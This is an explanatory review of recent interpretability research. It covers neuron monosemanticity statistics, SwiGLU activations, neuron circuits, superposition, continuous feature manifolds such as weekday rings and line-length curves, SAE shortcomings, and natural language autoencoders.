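| GPT-2 XL, in 2026 | Neurons with one main meaning, from a random sample of 500 | about 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, in 2026 | Neuron poles with one main job | roughly 90% |

The middle figure, which Hindustan Times reports, is the most informative for this comparison because GPT-2 XL is the same model in both years. The change from 1.7% to 70% must therefore come from better tools, a different standard or both. Sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, too small to explain the change.

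Counting poles also makes the result look better than counting neurons would. A neuron that responds to French recipes when its activation is positive and to tax law when it is negative has two roles, but it counts as two poles with one role each, and both are included in the 90%. If 90% of poles have one role and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81% of neurons have one role at each pole, and many of those have two roles in total. The two signs push the model's output in opposite directions, which is a good reason to count them separately, but most earlier studies didn't.

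Cammarata adds in a footnote that the figure depends on how deep the neurons are in the network, what the researcher considers one thing, and where the researcher sets the threshold for weak activations. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines. In the sets he has examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when he considered only their strong activations, but these samples were small.

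Errors can also go the other way. Some of the Titanic neuron's apparently unrelated jobs were cases where the next word was "boat", which the tool missed because it looked only at earlier text. He included an overall score because early reviewers felt they lacked a reference point without one, and he asks readers to treat it as a rough indication of what kind of network this is.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*.

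### Strong activations, modes and descriptions

The companion paper by Tigges and colleagues, from 10 November 2026, replaces much of this informal judgement with measurements. They begin with three ways that describing neurons could have failed. Individual neurons might rarely have an identifiable role, so that only groups or directions were meaningful. A neuron might take extreme values on a range of texts that no short description covers. Or descriptions might be too vague to predict when a neuron fires and how strongly.

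They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides each MLP layer into many blocks and uses only a few of them on any given token. Its neurons have the SwiGLU design, in which the activation is SiLU(g·x) × (u·x). The strength and sign of an activation depend on both factors:

| Gate value g·x | Up value u·x | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 |
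| −3 | 2 | −0.28 |
| −3 | −2 | 0.28 |

The activation is strong and has the same sign as u·x when the gate is open. When the gate is nearly shut, SiLU outputs a small negative number, so the activation is weak and has the opposite sign to u·x. A weak positive activation can therefore come from multiplying two negative factors, and it may occur on quite different texts from a strong one.

To test whether the weak activations matter, Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% on each pass through the model, leaving 320 of every 4,096 neurons. The language modelling loss rose by 2.9%. A loss of 2.00, for example, would rise to about 2.06, and the typical probability for the correct next token would be about 6% lower.

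This is a small effect for removing so much, but an average over all tokens can hide damage to particular skills. The researchers also discuss restoring reasoning by putting back "double-negative" activations, those in the last row of the table, so some of the weak activations are evidently useful. They conclude that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. A neuron could be hard to interpret over most of the range in between, but its activations there would have little effect on the model's output.

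Tigges and colleagues next investigated what the strong activations do. They traced which earlier neurons drove an activation and which later neurons used its output. They call this small network around the neuron a subcircuit. By comparing subcircuits from many texts, they could group those with the same computational function into clusters, or modes. A traditional study would instead collect the texts that activate a neuron and look for a common subject.

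Suppose a neuron responds to both recipes and chemistry papers. If similar earlier neurons drive it in both cases and later neurons use it in the same way, perhaps to predict a quantity, the two kinds of text could belong to one mode. If the subcircuits differ, the neuron has two modes, even if somebody can think of a word that covers both. Counting modes this way depends less on the observer's imagination than the V-shape story did, but it still depends on how similar two subcircuits must be to count as the same.

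Most neurons had either a single mode or one with overwhelmingly more causal effect than the rest. Others had several, and one neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes. The researchers write that "some neurons are genuinely polysemantic," a more cautious claim than the title of Cammarata's essay.

A method that finds few modes in neurons might also find few modes in anything else. As a control, Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines. A random direction is an arbitrary weighted sum of neurons that we have no particular reason to think the network uses. If random directions had equally few modes, the results would reflect the clustering more than the neurons. The abstract gives headline figures only for neurons, without the margin over these baselines that would show neurons are special.

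They then had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions in ordinary language. To test a description, they gave it to another model, the judge, which had to use it in three ways:

- For detection, the judge predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- For simulation, it predicted the neuron's activation token by token, in the range where activations are strong. The researchers measured how much of the damage from removing the neuron these predictions could repair, and the answer was 73% of what was repairable.
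- For input synthesis, it wrote text designed to activate the neuron. This text produced stronger activations than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because random text is an easy alternative. With a description as vague as "something about geography", the judge could tell a passage about Colorado from a random one most of the time. Strong activations are also rare. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in 1 of every 100 passages and the judge makes 5% errors in both directions. In 10,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 of the 100 with strong activations but also wrongly flag 495 others, so about five in six of the flagged passages would be wrong.

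Simulation is a harder test because the judge also has to get the amounts roughly right. If removing a neuron does 100 units of damage and the best possible simulation could repair 80, a score of 73% means the description repairs about 58. Input synthesis is also hard to pass by accident, since the neuron has to respond to new text. But it tests only the very top of the range, where Tigges and colleagues say their descriptions are most precise.

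All of these figures come from Goodfire, which sells interpretability and so benefits from claims that models are legible. Investors valued the company at $1.25 billion in February, according to IBTimes UK. Its interest in the narrower comparison between neurons and SAEs is less clear, because it used to offer SAEs itself. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* announced a desktop interface built on SAEs, which the company had deprecated by February 2026.

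In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to both publications, testingthewaters (2026) praises the work but stresses the distribution of prompts the researchers use. One of the original reasons for interpretability was to explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour in situations unlike the training data. A neuron's description may be accurate on ordinary text and still miss what the neuron does in those situations.

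### What a neuron writes

Most descriptions of a neuron cover only the input side, meaning the texts on which it fires. Shone and Dunlap instead look at the output side, meaning what the neuron adds to the residual stream. The output should be simpler, since a neuron can fire on many different texts but always adds a multiple of the same vector w. They describe a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on and off.

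The "John" neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct shows how describing a neuron by its inputs differs from describing it by its output. It is active both when the model has to name the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it has to name the author of the fourth Gospel. A researcher looking only at the inputs would find two unrelated subjects, and the automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John. In both cases, the neuron's output promotes the token "John".

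Shone and Dunlap use this approach to revisit three objections to studying neurons, one of which is that neurons mix unrelated concepts. They read the output vectors with a tool called the J-lens and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

This figure is evidence against a particular kind of mixture, in which a single w pushes the model towards, say, both "John" and "purple" whenever the neuron fires. It is compatible with neurons that fire on many unrelated texts. It also doesn't count a neuron as mixed if it adds one concept when positive and another when negative, since the neuron can't do both at once. A mixed w would be a serious problem for anyone who wanted to control a model with it, because they couldn't add one concept without the other. Such control seems feasible, since Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the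 Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons steer models about as well as trained methods do.

Another objection is that representations change from layer to layer, so a vector that means "John" in one layer might mean something else in a later one. Shone and Dunlap tested this by moving neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. If this holds up, a researcher could use one vocabulary for neuron outputs throughout most of the model.

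The last objection is that a model may spread a fact over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap largely accept this. Someone usually has to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, because the model can recall the fact through several paths. But the neurons on those paths generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a person could read from them how the model reaches an answer, even though no single neuron contains it. This claim is weaker than the claim that each fact has its own neuron, and much more plausible.

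### Circuits made of neurons

Arora and colleagues published their study in the proceedings of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, so unlike the three publications above, it went through peer review. They asked how many neurons a researcher needs to account for a behaviour, and whether fewer SAE features would suffice.

They used the subject-verb agreement test from Marks and colleagues on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. In the original study, circuits of neurons had to be much larger than circuits of SAE features. Arora and colleagues think such comparisons looked at the wrong numbers. An MLP layer's neurons have activations a₁, a₂ and so on, and the layer's output is

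a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ

Each coordinate of an MLP layer's output is a mixture of all the layer's neuron activations. Earlier studies treated these coordinates as neurons, but the nonlinear function acts on the activations before the mixing, so only the activations form a privileged basis. Arora and colleagues found that using activations instead of outputs made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

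They judged each circuit by two measures. Let m be the model's preference for the correct verb form over the wrong one. The researchers set everything outside the circuit C to its average value and compute

faithfulness = (m(circuit only) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

where "nothing" means that every unit has its average value. If the full model scores 4, the averaged model 0 and the circuit alone 3.8, then faithfulness is 0.95. For completeness, they do the reverse, averaging the circuit and leaving the rest of the model intact. Here a value near 0 is best, since it means that the rest can't do the task without the circuit.

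Circuits made of neurons still had to be somewhat larger than circuits made of SAE features when each unit's importance was estimated with the method Marks and colleagues had used. Arora and colleagues replaced that method with RelP, which needs only one backward pass through the model. RelP treats each nonlinear function as multiplication by the number it applied on the current input. A unit's importance is then the change in its activation multiplied by the slope of m in this simplified model.

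RelP halves the slopes at the gate to avoid counting credit twice. A SwiGLU activation is the product of two factors, and multiplying either factor by its slope gives the whole product. If the activation is 6, each factor would get credit for 6, for a total of 12. With the slopes halved, each gets 3 and the total is 6.

On this measure, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, counting the same neuron at two positions in a sentence as two. This made neurons about as sparse a basis as SAE features. The researchers chose the circuits using the simplified model but tested them on the real one, with sentences they had held back. The result also held without carefully matched pairs of sentences, which matters because most behaviours don't have such pairs.

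A second experiment used a task that requires an intermediate step, such as naming the capital of the state that contains a given city. Small sets of neurons carried out specific steps that a person can describe, such as going from the city to its state, and changing those neurons changed the model's answer.

The agreement experiment shows less about whether neurons have names, because a circuit can be small even if nobody can say what any of its 200 neurons means. The study undermines the argument that neurons are too numerous to use for tracing computations, but it doesn't establish how many of them have good names, which the other work addresses.

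### Clean neurons and a crowded residual stream

Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, language models could still have superposition in the residual stream. Each neuron takes its input from the stream and adds its output back to it, and the stream has far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons.

In Qwen3-8B, 442,368 neurons write to a stream of a few thousand dimensions, roughly 100 neurons per dimension, so their output vectors can't all be at right angles to one another. If most of these neurons write something different, the stream contains more meanings than dimensions, in overlapping directions, which is what superposition means. Cammarata found that larger models have narrower neurons, which would increase the number of distinct meanings and the overlap between them.

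None of the four studies shows enough duplication among neurons to avoid this argument's conclusion. Many neurons could write the same things, as might be expected if outputs keep their meaning across layers. But for every meaning to have its own dimension, there would have to be about a hundred neurons per meaning on average.

The three arrows from *Toy Models of Superposition* are a small example of the same point. They store three features in two dimensions, which is superposition by construction. If the three readings after the ReLU are treated as neurons, each neuron is active only when its own feature is present. Each would therefore get a perfect one-word label, although its strength is wrong when two features occur together. A researcher who examined only these neurons would see no sign of superposition.

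If a model stores features in superposition in the residual stream and its neurons unpack them, we should therefore expect clean neurons. The retraining of InceptionV1 and the "iy" example are evidence about how neurons come to have several meanings, but they provide little evidence about how the stream stores what passes between layers. A researcher who wants to read the stream or an attention layer's output directly still has to work without a privileged basis, and a list of named neurons doesn't remove that difficulty.

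Neurons might also carry features jointly. In the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied, the Arabic script feature had substantial weights on 27 neurons, and no single neuron matched it. Each of those neurons could have a sensible name, such as "several non-English languages", and a person could read all 27 names without learning that the model distinguishes Arabic. Cammarata's challenge to believers in superposition to show another circuit like the one in *Zoom In* is fair, but naming neurons one at a time wouldn't settle whether they carry features jointly.

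## The case that meaning is continuous

Neurons and sparse autoencoder (SAE) features both give a researcher a list of units, each with a strength. Researchers who think that meaning is continuous object that the labels on such a list don't show how close the meanings are to each other. On the list, "Tuesday" is no more closely connected to "Wednesday" than to "tax law". But in a model's activation space, Tuesday can lie next to Wednesday and further from Friday, and the model may use those distances when it computes an answer.

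A bolder claim is that the states between two named points have meanings of their own. If so, any set of names divides the space in places where the model has no boundary. There is now good evidence that models encode relationships as distances. The evidence about the states in between is more mixed and varies a lot by concept.

### Robins, penguins and coffee

The idea that meaning is continuous goes back at least to the 1980s, when Geoffrey Hinton and other neural network researchers argued for distributed representations, in which each concept is a pattern over many units and each unit takes part in many concepts. Similar concepts then have similar patterns. If a network learns that robins lay eggs, its predictions about sparrows change too, because many of the same units are active for both. A network with one unit per bird would have to learn the fact separately for sparrows.

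Paul Smolensky went further and argued that the pattern for a concept changes with its context. In his example, subtracting the pattern for an empty cup from the pattern for a cup of coffee leaves the pattern for coffee as it appears in a cup, a brown liquid with a flat surface. The same subtraction for a can of coffee leaves the pattern for a brown powder. The two patterns overlap but aren't identical, and neither is the definitive pattern for coffee. A researcher who labels a single direction "coffee" has found, at best, something like their average.

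Psychologists were finding gradations in human categories at about the same time. Eleanor Rosch showed in the 1970s that people consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin is. *The Prediction-Measurement Gap* (Plisiecki, 2026) summarises the resulting picture, in which a concept is a region of a space, typical examples lie near its centre, and distance reflects similarity. The label "bird" applies equally to the robin and the penguin, so it doesn't record how typical each one is or how similar they are.

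Defenders of named categories can also draw on Rosch's work. In her account, categories follow bundles of attributes that tend to occur together in the world. Chairs share many attributes and differ clearly from tables, whereas pieces of furniture share few attributes, and kitchen chairs share only a few more than chairs in general. So a category can have fuzzy edges without being arbitrary.

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025) looked for both human categories and the gradations within them in language models. They used 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic experiments in which people had rated how typical each item was of its category. For each item they took the token embedding, the vector a model assigns to a word before it processes any context. They sorted these vectors into as many clusters as there were human categories, then measured how well the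 clusters matched the categories with a score that is about 0 for a chance match and 1 for a perfect one. The models scored clearly above chance.

The models did much worse on typicality. Shani and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between the embeddings of each item and its category's name, such as "robin" and "bird", and compared it with people's ratings of how typical the item is. The correlations were mostly weak. The researchers also gave each set of categories a score that combines the information needed to specify an item's category with the variation among items in the same category. The models' clusters scored better than the human categories, which suggests that models favour compact categories over fine distinctions.

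This result is slightly awkward for the continuous view, because the models matched the categories but not the gradations. But the typicality test is crude, since the embedding of the word "bird" needn't lie at the centre of the region for birds, and a model could compute a penguin's typicality in later layers.

The clusters in *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (Grindrod and Grindrod, 2025) are weaker evidence for discrete meanings than they look. Grindrod and Grindrod sorted the 50,265 token embeddings of RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019, into 200 clusters, and they list 67 whose words clearly share a meaning, such as body parts, time zones and Halloween figures. They also compared the clusters with people's ratings of words. In a cluster with words like "horrible" and "disgusting", 79% of the rated words scored below 4 out of 9 for pleasantness, compared with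 18% of all the rated words in the vocabulary.

Grindrod and Grindrod wanted to know whether the embeddings contain any information about meaning, and these results are good evidence that they do. But the results don't show that the meanings come in separate groups, because the clustering method, k-means, returns as many clusters as the researcher asks for, whatever the data. Asked for four clusters of points spread evenly along a line, it divides the line into quarters. Cutting a smooth gradient from unpleasant to pleasant words into pieces would also produce clusters with lopsided ratings. Some of RoBERTa's boundaries seem to follow spelling, with "Blue" and "Chocolate" in one cluster of colours and flavours and "orange" and "chocolate" in another.

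### Seven days in a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched language models for features that need more than one dimension. Putting any two features side by side makes a two-dimensional one, so the researchers needed a stricter definition. They call a feature reducible if some rotation splits it into parts that are statistically independent or that are never active together. Latitude and longitude could be separate features because they are roughly independent, as could dog breeds, because a dog has only one breed.

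A circle doesn't split into two coordinates that are independent, or into two that are never active together. If x = cos θ and y = sin θ, then x = 1 forces y to be 0, so the coordinates aren't independent. Both are non-zero at most angles, so they are usually active together.

Engels and colleagues found such features by grouping SAE dictionary columns that point in similar directions, rebuilding the activations from one group at a time, and plotting the results. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century each formed a circle in the right order. Mistral 7B had circles for days and months.

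A model can have a circle without using it. GPT-2 answered only 8 of 49 questions like "Two days from Monday is" correctly, about as many as it would get by guessing. Mistral 7B got 31 right and Llama 3 8B got 29, so the researchers used these two models for an intervention. They numbered the days from 0 to 6 and trained a linear probe to map the activation on the day's token to

circle(d) = (cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7))

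They then replaced the point for the day in the prompt with the point for another day and set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts. For example, if they replace Monday's point with Thursday's in "Two days from Monday is", a model that uses the circle to identify the day should answer "Saturday" instead of "Wednesday". In early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the new day. The rest of the activation was the same for every prompt, so the circle alone was enough to specify the starting day.

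It's less clear that the models do the sum by moving round the circle. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites later work in which a model represents cyclic concepts as circles but doesn't compute with them. Goodfire's *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026) describes a general-purpose addition module in Llama 3.1 8B that works on circular representations of numbers, so the computation may still involve a circle, but a different one.

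The intervention also used only seven points, and Engels and colleagues noticed that these lie at the corners of a heptagon with nothing between them. To look for intermediate states, they gave Mistral 7B phrases like "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". The early phrase shifted towards Sunday and the late one towards Tuesday. This is close to the evidence for continuity that Anthropic's lab notes describe, using the example of midnight on Tuesday.

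Gupta and colleagues tested this further in October 2026 and concluded that the ring behaves more like seven separate states. They found the same shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but only small ones. Neighbouring days average about 51 degrees apart, so if the ring represented time continuously, midnight should be about 26 degrees from noon. Clock times moved the representation by at most 6.3 degrees, and phrases like "very rainy" moved it about as far.

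The model represents the time of day in a direction almost at right angles to the plane of the weekdays. Gupta and colleagues used prompts like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and calculated which hour the model predicted. When they moved the weekday's activation halfway to its neighbour along the ring, the predicted hour changed by about a minute at most. A push of the same size in the time-of-day direction moved the hour 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later.

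A position between two days could also represent uncertainty about which day it is. But for prompts like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", activations mostly stayed near the line from the centre to one of the two days, and moved towards the centre as the odds became more even.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues at Goodfire report a precise correspondence between models' internal geometry and their behaviour. When they steered a model around the weekday ring, for example, its output changed smoothly. They intervened late in the model, where a change in activation translates almost directly into a change in word probabilities. One result, from Gupta and colleagues, counts against continuity. They moved around the ring in equal steps at layer 2 instead, and the output hardly changed near each day but changed rapidly between days.

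Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that weekdays are an unfavourable test of continuity because there are only seven. They also don't fully understand why some regions are less sensitive to small changes than others, so the steps are only suggestive evidence of separate states. Still, the best-known example of a continuous feature seems to have natural breaks that match those in ordinary language. A list of labels would lose the information in its circular order, but seven names and their order would describe the ring quite well.

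### Counting the characters in a line

The number of characters in a line of text is a better candidate, since it takes many values and 42 really is between 41 and 43. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku uses this number to break lines. A lot of text, such as old emails and source code, has a fixed maximum width. The model receives only tokens, not the page layout, so to continue such text correctly it has to track the current line's length, infer the maximum width from earlier lines, and determine whether the next word will fit.

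The researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and searched a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE, for features related to the number of characters so far in the line. Among its 10 million features they found ten, each active over a range of counts, such as roughly 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. The ranges overlap, so two features are usually active at once, and the ranges get wider as the line gets longer.

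A simplified version shows how ten features can represent 150 counts. Suppose the features peak 10 characters apart, and each falls steadily to zero by its neighbour's peak. At 43 characters, the feature for 40 has an activation of 0.7 and the feature for 50 has 0.3, and

0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 50 = 43

The names of the two active features only narrow the count to between 40 and 50. Their relative strengths indicate where it falls in that range, but you can use them only if you know the features are neighbours on one scale.

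Gurnee and colleagues also averaged the model's activations at each count from 1 to 150. These averages form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. The ten features are spaced along the whole curve. Mixing neighbouring features closely reproduces the curve between them, with slight kinks near each feature.

A curve that bends through six dimensions is a compromise between putting all the counts on a straight line and giving each its own dimension. Nearby counts have similar vectors, and distant ones are easy to tell apart. A linear probe can predict the count very accurately, but if all the counts lay on one line, any linear readout could only rise or fall steadily along it, so no later component could easily pick out counts near 45. Giving every count its own dimension would solve this problem but would require 150 dimensions.

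To check that the model uses the curve, the researchers removed the six-dimensional space from an early layer. The model's predictions got much worse when the next token was a line break and hardly changed otherwise. They also took a prompt whose last line had 42 characters and changed its apparent length. If μ₄₂ is the average activation at 42 characters and μ_c the average at some other count c, the new activation is

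a′ = a − μ₄₂ + μ_c

Changing only the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

The geometry is most useful for explaining the next step, which uses a second curve for the maximum width. Certain attention heads rotate one curve so that it lines up with the other at an offset. With an offset of 5, for example, a count of 45 would line up with a width of 50, and the head would respond most strongly when about five characters remain. Several heads with different offsets together give a good estimate of the space left. The model represents this estimate, r, and the length of the next word, w, in nearly perpendicular directions. The word doesn't fit if w − r is greater than zero, and a single flat boundary can separate these cases from the rest.

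You could also describe all of this with separate features, by listing how each feature for the count interacts with each feature for the width. Gurnee and colleagues consider the two descriptions equivalent in cases like this one, but they say the list imposes a "complexity tax" by breaking one mechanism into many small pieces. This is probably the best argument for the continuous view, because it is based on explaining a computation rather than on how a plot looks.

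However, the researchers found the mechanism only because they started with features. Their earlier attempts to find it by probing and patching activations directly had little success, because they were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. They also warn that the geometric approach takes researchers a lot of time and works best when they already know which continuous variable to look for.

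T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) describes similar curves in several open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. The curve was less regular in GPT-2, which predicts line breaks badly. T-Tech also found that automatic descriptions of the relevant SAE features often sounded plausible but left out that the features track position. This replication measured only correlations, so the causal evidence still comes only from Anthropic's experiments on one Claude model.

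### Why curves form and how SAEs break them up

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) offer a theory in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*. They treat a feature as something with a value, such as a date or a colour, and assume distances between the values. The model maps each value to a vector. If the similarity of two vectors depends in the right way on the distance between their values, the vectors form a manifold whose shape reflects those distances.

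Suppose vectors of length 1 represent values, and the vectors for two values a small distance d apart have a cosine similarity of about 1 − k²d²/2, where k is a constant. The squared distance between the vectors is 2 minus twice their similarity, or about k²d², so the vectors are about kd apart. The path along the manifold between two distant values consists of many such small steps, so its length is k times the distance between the values. The straight line between the two vectors is usually shorter.

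On a circle of seven evenly spaced days, for example, the path along the curve from Monday to Thursday is three times as long as the path from Monday to Tuesday, while the straight-line distance is only about 2.2 times as long. To find how far apart two meanings are in the model, a researcher should therefore measure along the curve. But the argument requires small steps along that curve, and if Gupta and colleagues are right about weekdays, the model has no states between the days.

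The training data could explain why similarity depends on distance. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* gives the example of months: January has more in common with February and December than with July, so neighbouring months tend to appear in similar contexts, and a model that learns these patterns efficiently will arrange the months in a circle. This makes it less surprising that circles are common, but it also makes them weaker evidence about how a model computes. The statistics of the text could produce a circle even if the model never uses the points between the months.

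Goodfire's own experiments suggest that steering a model can work better along a curve than along a straight line. The company trained a small model to predict images of a car moving in a valley, and the model represented the car's position along a curve. When the researchers moved the model's activation along that curve, the car moved smoothly up and down the hill. When they moved it in a straight line from one position to another, the images became garbled, and sometimes the car jumped to a different place because the line had crossed another part of the curve. This is a toy model of one continuous quantity, so the result illustrates what can go wrong more than it provides evidence about language models.

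Goodfire also gives an example of how SAE labels can obscure a curve in a language model. Along this curve, words run from perfect rhymes with "-ore", like "door", through near-rhymes like "car" to poor ones like "wire". The 23 SAE features that reconstruct the curve have labels such as 'Words beginning with "Hor"' and "Human evolutionary history". None of the labels is about rhyme. Some may accurately describe the texts that activate their features, but a person could read all 23 without guessing what the features have in common.

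Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, which summarises Bhalla, Fel and colleagues' *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), explains how this happens. An SAE can shatter a curve by giving each point its own feature, or capture it compactly by using a few features as coordinates for the whole curve. In artificial data, SAEs did one or the other, depending on how many features they could use at once. In real models, Goodfire mostly finds something in between, which it calls dilution: each feature covers a region, and the regions overlap. For example, on a temperature curve, one feature's label is about cold weather and another's about extreme heat.

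Goodfire now groups features that tend to be active together and examines the shape each group spans. It reports finding many manifolds in Llama 3.1 8B this way. These are in-house results from a company that has promoted SAEs, then geometry, then neurons. Geometry and neurons aren't necessarily in conflict. Each curve detector in InceptionV1 is a single neuron with a clear name, and together the detectors cover a circle of orientations, much as the ten counting features cover their curve.

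### What a complete list could still miss

Other arguments are against the strong feature hypothesis, the claim that everything a model represents is a nameable feature. Its critics accept that many directions have names but deny that a long enough list of features would amount to an understanding of the model.

Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes and combines them freely. Six features describe it fully, but a larger dictionary might instead learn nine, one for each combination, such as "red circle" and "blue square". Each of the nine would be easy to name, but the list would hide that colour and shape vary separately. In the extreme case, a dictionary could have one entry for every text in its training data. Borges's character Funes, who has a perfect memory, gives every number its own name and can't see that this defeats the purpose of a number system. A dictionary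 with 150 separate names for line lengths would have the same defect.

The critics also doubt that every useful variable corresponds to something in the text. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter. The counter has a precise role, but it doesn't stand for any property of the input or output. If a language model had a variable like this, a researcher might find no common subject in the texts that activated it, and would need to understand the surrounding computation to name the variable.

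The broadest objection is that a system can act on knowledge it doesn't represent anywhere. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this tacit representation. A chess program may prefer one move to another because it has searched 200 moves ahead. It stores the result of the search, but no internal variable represents why the move is better. If a language model pursued a goal through many small dispositions that together favour it, a search for a "goal" feature could find nothing, even with a perfect dictionary of features.

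This is a serious problem for enumerative safety but a much smaller one for finding and changing particular features. Chess programs show only that tacit knowledge is possible, and nobody has shown that a language model contains a search like theirs. None of these arguments requires meaning to be continuous. Even if colour and shape each had three sharply separate values, the nine-entry list would still be a bad one.

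### "Position in the line" is also a name

Defenders of features reply to the evidence from curves that the character count has a short name, "position in the line", and so does its value, 42. The ten labels for ranges of characters are clumsy, which is a reason to replace them with one better label. A feature with several dimensions can still be linear, and in that case, according to Anthropic's notes, most existing methods would need little change. Engels and colleagues similarly keep the idea that a model's state is a sum of many features, most of them inactive at any moment, but allow each feature to have a few dimensions.

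The weekday experiments provide some support for this. Gupta and colleagues collected web page excerpts that each ended in a day of the week, and found that the same day had very different activations in different contexts, with a typical spread of 0.65 times the radius of the ring. This looks like Smolensky's coffee example. But when they swapped in the other six days after the same text, the activations for all seven shifted together, and subtracting this common shift reduced the spread to 0.23 times the radius. So the context mostly adds the same shift to every weekday rather than changing how the weekday itself is represented, as you would expect if features add up.

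For the character count, the reply fully works only if the entry on the list includes both a name and a map from counts to points on the curve, since the attention heads that detect the end of a line work by rotating that curve. The name "position in the line" identifies what the model is tracking, but explaining how it makes the comparison requires the shape. A list of named variables, each with its own scale and shape, is a reasonable feature ontology, but it's quite different from the list of separate directions described in the early SAE papers.

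It also leaves unclear which directions to name. Anthropic's notes describe a multidimensional feature as something like an infinite collection of one-dimensional ones, none of them privileged. You could name the directions for 40 and 50 characters, or just as well those for 45 and 55. Gurnee and colleagues did find similar features in dictionaries of different sizes, so SAEs may tend to divide the curve in similar places, but the model's use of the count doesn't obviously depend on those divisions.

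The reply is harder to apply when nobody knows what the variable is. The rhyme curve has a name that anyone can understand after seeing the words in order. Other shapes may not correspond to any quantity people have thought of, and Gurnee and colleagues expect the geometric approach to be difficult for concepts without an obvious scale. In those cases, calling the shape "a multidimensional feature" identifies the type of object without explaining what it means.

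Defining "feature" too broadly could also make the claim impossible to disprove. With enough dimensions, a model's entire state would count as a single feature, "the meaning of the text so far". The irreducibility test is meant to prevent this by counting something as one feature only if it doesn't split into simpler ones. In practice, Engels and colleagues had to replace the yes-or-no test with measures of degree, which they admit may be subjective. They also found few multidimensional features that they could interpret, and didn't know whether such features are rare or their method missed them.

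Extra dimensions don't help with tacit knowledge, because if no part of a model's activations represents the reason behind a decision, there is no curve to name either.

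## The case for describing states in sentences instead of a fixed list

A list of neurons, SAE features or curves has a fixed vocabulary. Ordinary language is more flexible because people can combine words. English has no word for "a user who writes in English but whose first language is probably Russian", but anyone can understand the phrase. Some researchers therefore train a model to write a new description of each state, without first agreeing on a list of parts.

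People who favor describing states in sentences agree with the defenders of features that people can put a model's states into words, and with the defenders of graded meaning that no list made in advance will fit every state. Their main difficulty is checking whether a fluent description is true.

### Turning an activation into text and back

The main example is the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al.). Like an SAE, an NLA compresses an activation and then rebuilds it, but the compressed form is a passage of text.

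An NLA consists of two models, both copied from the language model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation h and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and produces a vector ĥ. Training aims to make the average of

‖h − ĥ‖²

as small as possible.

The verbalizer's prompt contains an instruction to describe a vector and a placeholder token. The researchers replace the placeholder's own vector with a scaled copy of the activation h, so h enters the model as if it were a word. The reconstructor runs the description through the same number of layers that produced h in the original model. A learned map then converts the reconstructor's activation at the last token into ĥ.

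At first, the verbalizer wrote nonsense because it had never received an activation from a middle layer as input. The researchers therefore started with a rough approximation by having Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and write down what a language model would need to keep track of at the end of each one. They trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries.

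The second stage uses reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes descriptions of an activation, the reconstructor estimates the activation from each one, and training makes the descriptions with the smallest errors more likely. The reconstructor also learns to rebuild activations more accurately from the descriptions. As with an SAE, a low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that the result makes sense to a person. The first stage and an added penalty help keep the text readable.

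The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (the NLA's average error) / (the average error from always guessing the mean activation)

If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. The first stage typically reached an FVE of 0.3–0.4, and the finished NLAs reached 0.6–0.8.

### Finding what nobody asked about

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. In one case, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language, and they then found such examples in the training data. A researcher could have trained a probe to detect "the user is a Russian speaker", but only after thinking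 of that possibility.

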